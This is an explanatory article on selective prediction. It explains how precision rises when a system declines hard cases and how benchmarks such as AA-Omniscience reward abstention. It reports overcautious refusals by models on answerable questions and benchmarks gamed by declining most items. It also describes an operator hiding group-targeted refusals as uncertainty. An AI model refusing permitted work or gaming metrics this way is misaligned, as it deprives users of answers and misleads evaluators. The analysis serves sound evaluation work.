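# Precision without coverage: how a system can look reliable by answering only easy cases, and what can be done about it

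## What do precision and coverage measure?

Selective prediction lets an automated system decline some cases. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) may leave a blurred scan to a radiologist, a language model may reply "I don't know", and an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may hand a job back. C. K. Chow analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970, and several research communities have since worked on the same problem under different names. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) lists "classification with a reject option", "selective classification" and "no-decision classification" among them. A system that declines when it is likely to be wrong makes fewer mistakes in the answers it gives, but a reader who sees only the error rate cannot tell a capable system from one that answered only easy cases.

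A *case* is one input to the system, such as an image, a question, or a task. An *answer* is an output that commits to a result, so that a grader can mark it right or wrong. An *abstention* is a choice not to answer, whether the system replies "I don't know", refuses, or passes the case to a person or another system. An abstention that passes the case on is also a *deferral*.

Suppose a system receives N cases, gets C of them right and E of them wrong, and abstains on the rest. Then:

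Precision = C / (C + E)

Coverage = (C + E) / N

Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Coverage is the share of all cases that it answers. If the system gives C correct answers and E wrong ones, its error rate among answers is E / (C + E). This is the *selective risk*, which equals one minus precision. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts and notes that selective risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, because the formula would divide by zero. Some papers call precision in this sense "selective accuracy". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, calls it "reliable accuracy", and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls it "correct given attempted".

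These measures have a more formal version for classifiers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, h and g. The function h produces a prediction for every input x, while g(x) equals 1 if the system releases that prediction and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of g, and selective risk is the expected loss over the inputs where g equals 1. In practice, g releases a prediction only if its confidence score is above a *confidence threshold*. Moving the threshold usually changes both coverage and selective risk, and a risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. A designer can therefore raise precision by changing g alone, without improving any of h's predictions.

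Graders of language models first have to decide what counts as an answer. Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, which uses a grading model to mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions and found that the model graded soft refusals and hedged replies inconsistently. They rewrote its instructions so that a reply that gives several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted. Terven and colleagues count an empty or truncated direct reply as an error rather than an abstention. Two evaluators can therefore report different coverage for the same replies.

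### The identity and the 1,000-case example

Multiplying the two measures cancels the number of answers:

Precision × coverage = C / N = the share of all cases that the system gets right

In the results of Haas and colleagues, two models with nearly the same precision got very different shares of the questions right because their coverage differed. Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1 percent of the questions it attempted, and GPT-5 was right on 53.8 percent. But Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5 percent of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6 percent, so they got 19.2 and 50.9 percent of the whole set right. GPT-5 Mini even had higher precision than GPT-4.1 (42.8 against 40.1 percent) while answering fewer than half as many questions correctly.

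In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 200 are easy and 800 are hard. System A answers all 1,000, while System B answers only the 200 easy ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases right (of 200) | 198 | 196 |
| Hard cases right (of 800) | 602 | 0 (declines all) |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 4 |
| Precision | 80% | 98% |
| Coverage | 100% | 20% |
| Share of all cases right | 80% | 19.6% |

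B has higher precision than A, 98 percent against 80. Yet A is more accurate on the 200 cases that B accepts, with 198 right (99 percent) against B's 196 (98 percent). If A had declined the same 800 cases as B, its precision would have been 99 percent, higher than B's. B's 18-point lead comes entirely from those 800 hard cases, which count towards A's precision but not B's.

A makes 196 more mistakes than B but also gives 604 more right answers. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a mistake does, and in some settings it would be worth giving up the extra right answers to avoid the extra mistakes. Even then, B's fewer mistakes would not be evidence that it is more accurate. The comparison also requires sorting the cases into easy and hard without relying on which ones B declined. If "hard" meant "whatever B declined", nobody could check whether B had declined the right ones.

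### Recall, calibration and the other "coverage"

In search and detection, precision usually has a narrower meaning that concerns only one class. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (Berry, 2026) gives the standard definitions for a tool that looks for relevant items in a large input. Precision is the share of the items it returns that are relevant, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false alarms. Recall is the share of the relevant items it finds, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number it misses.

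In Berry's running scenario, one item in ten is relevant. A tool that returned a single relevant item from an input of 1,000 would have 100 percent precision and 1 percent recall. Berry calls such a tool useless, because a person would still have to search the entire input for the other 99 relevant items. A fraud detector that flags only the most blatant frauds has the same fault as system B in a milder form. But the detector labels the frauds it misses "not fraud" instead of abstaining on them, so its coverage is 100 percent and only its recall is low, which makes recall the figure to ask for when assessing a detector.

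High precision may not be the right aim. For critical searches, Berry prefers a tool with 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision to one with 90 percent recall and 70 percent precision. If 100 of the same 1,000 items are relevant, a person using the first tool would have to check 200 results instead of about 129, but would find all 100 relevant items instead of 90.

Coverage also differs from recall in that it counts wrong answers. When every question in a set has an answer, the closest measure to recall is the share of all questions answered correctly. In the example, that share is 19.6 percent for B, slightly below its coverage of 20 percent. Wei and colleagues call this share "overall correct" and describe it as similar, but not identical, to recall.

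Calibration is a separate measure of whether stated confidence matches how often a system is right. If a perfectly calibrated system attaches 75 percent confidence to a group of answers, 75 percent of them are correct. A perfectly calibrated system can still be bad at choosing what to answer. System A could attach 80 percent confidence to every one of its 1,000 answers and be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, since 800 are right. But the scores would be useless for abstaining, because any threshold would release all the answers or none. Abstention needs a ranking that puts likely successes above likely failures, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking.

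Calibration can also be misleading when evaluators measure it only on the answers a system gives. Ravikumar (2026) warns in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a model which answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, so these calibration figures also need to be reported with coverage.

"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that return a set of possible answers instead of one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that coverage in this sense is the probability that the set contains the true value, and that the methods guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α on average over test cases, for an error level α that the user picks. A set that lists every possible answer always meets this condition, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out. A conformal method can therefore reach 100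 percent coverage with a completely uninformative output, whereas in selective prediction 100 percent coverage means that the system answered every case.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a rule that connects the two ideas. The user caps the size of the set, and the system abstains when the set exceeds the cap. From here on, "coverage" means the share of cases that the system answers.

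### Why a system abstains

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they come from the model's knowledge, the query or human values. In practice, these correspond roughly to cases where the system does not know the answer, the question has no answer, or a policy forbids answering.

In the 1,000-case example, lack of knowledge is the only reason to decline. Every case has a right answer and no rule forbids giving it, so a better system could have answered the 800 cases that B declined.

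When a question has no answer, abstaining is the correct response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody has established, and some leave out a detail that the answer depends on. In one, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A system that named a dose would raise its coverage without deserving credit for it. A system should therefore not be expected to answer every question in a set that includes unanswerable ones. Wen and colleagues include a measure that avoids this problem by counting abstentions only on questions the system should have answered.

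Kirichenko and colleagues also measure precision and recall for abstention itself. Here, precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A model can score well on abstention precision and badly on precision as defined above.

A model can refuse, on policy grounds, questions it could have answered correctly. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a testing company's page on a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, reports a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity. When Fable 5 refused, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Together they scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56 percent, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Neither score is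 Fable 5's precision, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one is a share of all questions, which does not distinguish refusals from mistakes.

Ravikumar would exclude policy refusals from capability scores and leave them to safety evaluations. That seems right for judging what a model knows, but for someone who needs an answer, a refusal lowers coverage like any other abstention. Refusals can also make models hard to compare. In September 2026, the bioinformatics company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one of the company's benchmarks. LatchBio had trouble comparing the model with Claude Opus 5, partly because the two models attempted tasks of different difficulty.

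### Where the fault lies

None of these reasons makes abstaining a fault in itself, but it is a fault to report or reward precision without the coverage at which the system achieved it. Ravikumar describes two models that both score 0.85, one abstaining 5 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If 0.85 is their precision, multiplying it by their coverage gives about 81 and 51 right answers per hundred cases.

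Raw counts of right or wrong answers have the same weakness. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Someone could cite the increase in correct answers to praise Mythos 5.1, or the increase in incorrect answers to criticize it, but both increases mostly reflect its higher coverage.

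A system can also become more precise without answering fewer questions. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Terven and colleagues compared a simple confidence filter with a trained component that judges which of a model's answers to release, using the same candidate answers for both. Replacing the filter with the trained component raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. The share of all questions answered correctly therefore rose from about 16 to about 26 percent. The system still declined more than two thirds of the questions, which readers can see when coverage is reported alongside risk.

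## How does declining hard cases raise precision, and when is it justified?

A selective system releases an answer only when its confidence score is high enough, and designers can compute that score in several ways. For an image classifier, a common score is the highest probability the network gives any class. Designers can also average the probabilities from several separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes a method that takes less computation. This method saves copies of one network during training and rejects inputs for which the later copies' predictions differ too much from the finished network's.

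Raising the confidence threshold, the score below which the system abstains, raises precision only if the answers it removes are right less often than the system's answers were before. In the 1,000-case example, System A is right on only 75.25 percent of the hard cases, so dropping them raises its precision from 80 to 99 percent. If it were more confident on hard cases than on easy ones, a threshold that removed the 200 easy cases would lower its precision to 75.25 percent.

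### The risk–coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the relation between selective risk and coverage the risk–coverage trade-off. When a system answers everything, its selective risk is its ordinary error rate. It can reach zero risk by rejecting every input, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call a trivial solution. They also warn that achieving very low risk may require rejecting more cases than many applications can accept.

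The table below gives System A's selective risk at five levels of coverage under four possible confidence scores. A's answers are the same in every column, and only the order in which it would withhold them differs. The "easy cases first" score separates easy cases from hard ones but does not distinguish among the hard ones.

| Coverage | Right answers first (ideal) | Easy cases first | Random order | Wrong answers first |
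|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 19.5% | 20% | 22.2% |
| 80% | 0% | 18.8% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 15.3% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 1% | 20% | 100% |

With the ideal score, A would decline exactly its 200 mistakes and reach 100 percent precision while still answering 80 percent of the cases. With the cruder score, its risk barely falls until most of the hard cases are gone. Yet at 20 percent coverage these two scores differ by a single percentage point. Someone who saw only A's precision at that coverage could hardly tell an excellent confidence score from a crude one, which is a reason to look at the whole curve. (Some researchers condense the curve into the area under it.)

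Precision can also rise overall while falling for some of the people a system serves. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), abstaining typically raises average accuracy but can either raise or lower accuracy for the group on which a classifier does worst. The paper explains this through the *margin* of each answer, which is the system's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. If F(m) is the share of answers with a margin of at most m, then at threshold τ:

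Precision = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The numerator of precision counts the right answers that clear the threshold, and F(−τ) counts the wrong answers that clear it. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 cases from one group right but makes most of its mistakes with high confidence. A threshold that removes 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones leaves 20 right and 30 wrong, so precision for that group falls from 60 to 40 percent.

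### What separates a real selective classifier from an ideal one

The ideal column in the table assumes perfect ranking. A system that is right on a share a of all cases when it answers everything would then have a precision of 1 at any coverage c up to a, and of a/c at higher coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, calls the difference between this ideal and a system's actual precision the selective classification gap. With the cruder score, System A's gap at 50 percent coverage is about 15 percentage points.

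Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes get them wrong. A model may be too simple to capture the right rule, so it fails on inputs that a better model would handle easily. Its confidence score may rank some wrong answers above right ones. A finite test set adds random error to the estimated threshold and precision, and this error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. Finally, training may stop short of the best model it could have found, or the system may receive inputs unlike those it trained on. The contributions from these five sources add up to an upper limit on the gap, and they interact. For instance, a larger model often gives better answers and also ranks them better.

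In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with image classifiers, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve. Recalibration did little, because many recalibration methods change the confidence values without changing their order, so the system accepts exactly the same cases at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can reorder a few cases. It made confidence match accuracy better but left the gap to the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

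Performance suffered more visibly on unfamiliar data. As the researchers corrupted test images more severely, the curve fell further below the ideal, and the classifiers made more of their mistakes with high confidence. The curve also fell below the ideal on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. A risk–coverage curve therefore describes a system on a particular collection of cases, and a threshold that gives 95 percent precision in one hospital may not give it in another.

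### How a language model comes to abstain

A language model can abstain without a programmed threshold, by writing "I don't know" or choosing an option that means the same. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether the model's confidence drives the decision to abstain. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and used 1,000 of them in a four-phase experiment.

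In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, using a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's accuracy. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it how likely the answer was to be correct. In the second phase, they repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, got 30.0 percent right and 13.4 percent wrong. Its precision rose from 63.7 to 69.1 percent.

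GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, wording or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77 percent confidence, and ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The 77 percent figure probably depends partly on the instructions, which warned that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

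These results might show only a correlation, so in the third phase the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They calculated the difference between its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked through 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of these questions without intervention. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the figure to 66.5 percent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent. Using a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed 67 percent of the effect to changes in confidence and 26 percent to changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

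This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, though perhaps not confidence alone. The researchers picked the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the model's probability for its best answer with its probability for the abstention option. The difference they injected may therefore partly represent a tendency to pick the abstention option regardless of confidence.

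The intervention also changed coverage a lot but precision only a little. Gemma was right on 59.2 percent of its answers when it answered 33.5 percent of the questions, and on 53.7 percent when it answered 93 percent of them. Only about half of the extra answers were right, so abstaining had removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

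GPT-4o's confidence was a much better guide, at 90 percent on the same measure, yet its precision rose by only 5.4 points. A perfect ranking would have raised its precision to 100 percent at that coverage. The gain was probably small partly because GPT-4o had no sharp cut-off, and whether it answered depended only loosely on its confidence.

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 percent. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more and its remaining answers became more accurate, but it was too cautious. When it was 80 percent confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46 percent, although it should have answered. Gemma's behavior barely changed under the original instructions until the threshold reached 80 percent, so the researchers had to reword them. They dropped a Llama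 model from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4 percent of the questions in the second phase, compared with 27 to 82 percent for the others. A model's coverage therefore depends on its general level of caution and the wording of the prompt, as well as on its knowledge.

Developers can also add abstention without changing the model itself. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right answers, because a model's two answers can disagree even when the first is right.

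### Chow's rule

Whether losing some right answers is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, the *error penalty*. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − λ(1 − p)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) > λ, and so:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

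This is a version of Chow's rule, the optimum rule for rejecting cases. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the rule and shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. The table gives the threshold for each of four penalties and the resulting scores of the two systems in the 1,000-case example.

| Error penalty λ | Answer if p is above | A, answering everything | A, answering only easy cases | B |
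|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 198 | 196 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 600 | 196 | 192 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 192 | 184 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1,000 | 180 | 160 |

Plain accuracy scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so any guess is worth making. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses a stranger's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If a wrong guess lost even one hundredth of a point, the model would score better on average by declining to answer.

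System A is right on 75.25 percent of the hard cases, just above the threshold at which answering is worthwhile with a penalty of 3. At that penalty, answering them gains it only 8 points, and at a penalty of 9 it lowers A's score sharply. System B, which declines all the hard cases, overtakes A once the penalty exceeds about 3.08. B's behaviour is therefore justified if a mistake does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, although A would outscore B if it declined the same cases.

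The rule extends to abstentions that cost something. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the general ratio, in which w_r, w_c and w_e are the costs of rejecting a case, classifying it correctly and classifying it wrongly:

(w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and an abstention scores 0. A system should then answer only when its chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), and abstain otherwise. If an abstention costs a points, for instance because a person has to take over, this threshold falls to (λ − a) / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 9 and an abstention cost of 1, it is 0.8 instead of 0.9.

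The same paper notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. Recalibration may not change the shape of the risk–coverage curve, but it affects where on the curve a fixed threshold lands. If System A reported 95 percent confidence on the hard cases, it would answer all of them at a penalty of 9 and score −1,000 instead of 180.

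Kalai and colleagues point out that partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. Giving 75 percent credit for an abstention and nothing for an error leads to the same choices as a penalty of 3. They also argue that no single penalty suits every question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They would therefore state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when a mistake would do little harm and abstain when it would do a lot.

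### What abstaining costs in right answers

On its SimpleQA page, OpenAI compares two of its small reasoning models to illustrate how much plain accuracy can fail to show. The last row of the table below, precision, can be calculated from the other three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Precision | 46% | 24% |

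o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone. But for every hundred questions, o4-mini gets two more right and 49 more wrong, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each wrong answer is penalized by more than about 0.04 of the credit for a right one. This is a strong case for abstaining in almost any use where a false answer does some harm.

Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini did not abstain enough for many purposes. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51, while a model that declined everything would score 0. gpt-5-thinking-mini also declined some questions it could have answered. Kalai and colleagues found that it became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompt stated how answers would be scored. Judging more accurately which answers are right would fix both faults, but more caution across the board would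 not.

Two systems tie when the penalty per error equals the number of right answers given up divided by the number of errors avoided. The next table shows this penalty for B against A, GPT-4o in the confidence experiment, and OpenAI's two models, with all counts per 1,000 questions.

| Comparison | Right answers given up | Errors avoided | Abstaining pays if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| System B instead of System A | 604 | 196 | 3.08 |
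| GPT-4o with an abstention option instead of without | 337 | 229 | 1.47 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini instead of o4-mini | 20 | 490 | 0.04 |

The last row compares two different models, so not all of the difference comes from abstaining. The three changes raise precision by 18, 5 and 22 percentage points, but the first loses about 75 times as many right answers per error avoided as the last. Readers can calculate that rate from precision and coverage together, but not from the precision gains alone.

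### A code reviewer with few false alarms

OpenAI faced this choice with a tool that looks for bugs in proposed code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted modestly lower recall, meaning more missed bugs, in exchange for fewer false alarms. Their reason is that programmers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a tool nobody uses catches nothing. They want each comment to maximize:

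P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here, C_saved is the loss that a correct comment spares the programmer. This is Chow's rule with an added penalty for the time a person spends checking. If a correct comment saves 1 point, a false alarm subtracts λ and checking subtracts v, then a comment is worth making when p is above (λ + v) / (1 + λ). With λ = 3 and v = 0.2, checking raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.8. Some accurate comments also fail the test. For example, pointing out a typo in a private notebook may save less effort than reading the comment takes.

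The company made the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses when training models to write code. It wants those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less because no programmer has to read them. Users of the deployed reviewer can also instruct it to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible.

By October 2025 the tool was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments, and more than 80 percent of reactions to comments were positive. These figures suggest people find the comments useful, but they cover only the comments the tool made. To estimate what it missed, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on bugs people had already found, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. They do report fewer follow-up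 bug fixes after code changes went in, but give no number.

When the reviewer makes no comment, the programmer also cannot tell whether it found nothing or found something too doubtful to mention. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### When low coverage is legitimate

A system may reasonably decline most of its cases if its errors do real harm, users can see how much it declines, and a person or another system can handle the declined cases.

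The penalty for a wrong answer has to reflect the harm it would do in actual use, because a high enough penalty can justify any amount of abstaining. At a penalty of 99, System A would gain nothing from answering even the easy cases, on which it is 99 percent accurate. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider selective classification appealing where partial coverage is acceptable or extremely low risk is needed, such as in medical diagnosis. But *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* notes that the relative harms are hard to quantify even there. A missed diagnosis may be far worse than an unnecessary test, and a developer who misjudges the difference will put the threshold in the wrong place.

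Users need to know the coverage to judge whether the added precision was worth the declined cases, and an overall figure may not be enough. The same thesis shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group of people. The model then declines their cases while still performing well overall, and the refusals appear to come from real uncertainty. The thesis proposes an audit that checks whether reported confidence is genuine. Coverage figures for each group would at least show which groups to investigate.

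A score of 0 for an abstention assumes that declining a case leaves nobody worse off. That is roughly true if a radiologist is waiting to read the scans that a classifier passes over. If there is no radiologist, the patient gets no diagnosis, and the abstention should score below 0. At a penalty of 9, System A loses an average of 1.475 points on each hard case it answers, so declining is better only if leaving the case unanswered, or finding someone else to answer it, would lose fewer points than that.

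## Which language-model benchmarks have rewarded answering less?

Most language-model benchmarks score only accuracy, which rewards guessing. Some newer ones remove the reason to guess by penalizing false statements, but several of these publish at least one metric that a model can improve by answering fewer questions or writing shorter texts. A well-documented example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

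### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. Models had to answer from memory, without search tools, and were instructed to be clear when they did not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

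A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partly correct reply is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in the four groups, then:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

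Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues call the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100 and has an error penalty of 1, so by Chow's rule a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

The hallucination rate divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not get fully right, including those it declined. It is easy to confuse with selective risk, which divides the wrong answers by the answers the model gave. The hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, which is worth measuring. But each abstention counts in the denominator and not as an error, so a model that knows very little can get an excellent rate by declining nearly everything.

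The table applies the formulas to Systems A and B from the 1,000-case example, and to two weaker systems.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 60 |
| System B | 196 | 4 | 800 | 98% | 0.5% | 19.2 |
| Weak system | 5 | 15 | 980 | 25% | 1.5% | −1 |
| System that declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | undefined | 0% | 0 |

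System A is right four times out of five but has the worst possible hallucination rate because it never declines. The weak system gets three of every four of its answers wrong, yet its rate is only 1.5 percent because it has 15 errors among the 995 questions it failed to get right. Partly correct replies count in the denominator but not as errors, so a model also lowers its rate when it gives a vague answer instead of a wrong one.

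### Why declining everything would have come fourth

The net score is harder to improve this way because it also counts right answers. It still favours abstention when the questions are hard enough. Leaving partly correct replies aside, the formula can be rewritten as:

Net score = 100 × coverage × (2 × precision − 1)

If a model's precision is below 50 percent, the last term is negative, and at that precision the model scores higher the less it answers. Most models had precision below 50 percent when the benchmark came out in November 2025. Only three of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and come fourth.

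Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had a higher net score than GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, although Haiku got 16 percent of the questions right and GPT-5 got 39 percent. Their hallucination rates, 26 and 81 percent, imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49 percent. Precision was therefore about 42 percent for Haiku and 44 percent for GPT-5, again leaving partly correct replies aside. GPT-5 was at least as reliable when it answered, but it ranked lower because it answered more often on a test where the average answer lost points.

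Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it is rare in practice. The lowest attempt rate among their 36 models was 42 percent, and the next lowest was 65 percent. They also suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer.

Their reply was accurate for the models they tested, but within about six months another model declined the vast majority of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that this model, which has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), scored −1, the best result in its size class. Similar models that guessed scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis called abstaining "the more honest posture", which is fair for a model this small given questions written for experts.

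The hallucination rate was much more misleading. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard ranked MiniCPM5-1B first with a rate of 1 percent, while the next model had a rate of 12 percent. MiniCPM5-1B's net score was −1, which together with its hallucination rate means that it answered at most about 1 percent of the questions correctly and gave more wrong answers than right ones.

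On the Hugging Face page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked why the model was beating the leading commercial systems in the ranking and called it an almost ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. The reply, apparently from the developers, was that a small model can achieve a high "non-hallucination" rate by often refusing to answer. They advised reading the figure together with the answer rate and accuracy, and said this was why they had not advertised the result.

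### A small model near the top in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions most models could already answer from *AA-Omniscience*, leaving 3,000 in version 1.1. On the current leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each. LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Liquid AI designed to run on phones and laptops, has the third-lowest, at 8 percent.

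Judging from its net score and accuracy, Fable 5.2 got about 12 percent of the questions wrong. These made up about 57 percent of the 21 percent it failed to get fully right. That share is its hallucination rate, and it was roughly seven times that of LFM3-1.7B, even though about 87 percent of Fable 5.2's answers were right.

Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives the small model's accuracy on the benchmark's public questions as 7.07 percent. Its net score was 0.50, so it answered about 6.6 percent of the questions wrong. It therefore attempted about 14 percent and got about half of those right. These are the company's own figures and cover only part of the test, but they should be a fair guide to the whole. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

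The next table compares LFM3-1.7B with its predecessor and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Liquid AI reported the share right, the hallucination rate and the net score. The other two columns follow from those figures if partly correct replies are left out.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Precision | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 6.6% | 52% | 7% | 0.5 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B (predecessor) | 8.8% | 41.9% | 17% | 46% | −33.2 |
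| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.2% | 41.2% | 24% | 47% | −28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 15.7% | 72.8% | 18% | 86% | −57.2 |

Ranking these models by net score almost reverses their ranking by right answers. LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5 4B have nearly the same precision, but Qwen3.5 4B scores 24 points lower because it attempted about 89 percent of the questions, while LFM2.5-2.6B attempted only about half.

However, LFM3-1.7B was more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. Its precision was 52 percent, whereas random abstention would have left it near its predecessor's 17 percent. Per hundred questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers than LFM2.5-2.6B and lost fewer than two right ones. Almost any user would prefer that, and a small model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong can pass the question to a search tool. Its third place shows that it rarely gives wrong answers, but the ranking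 is a poor guide for someone who needs a model that answers many questions correctly.

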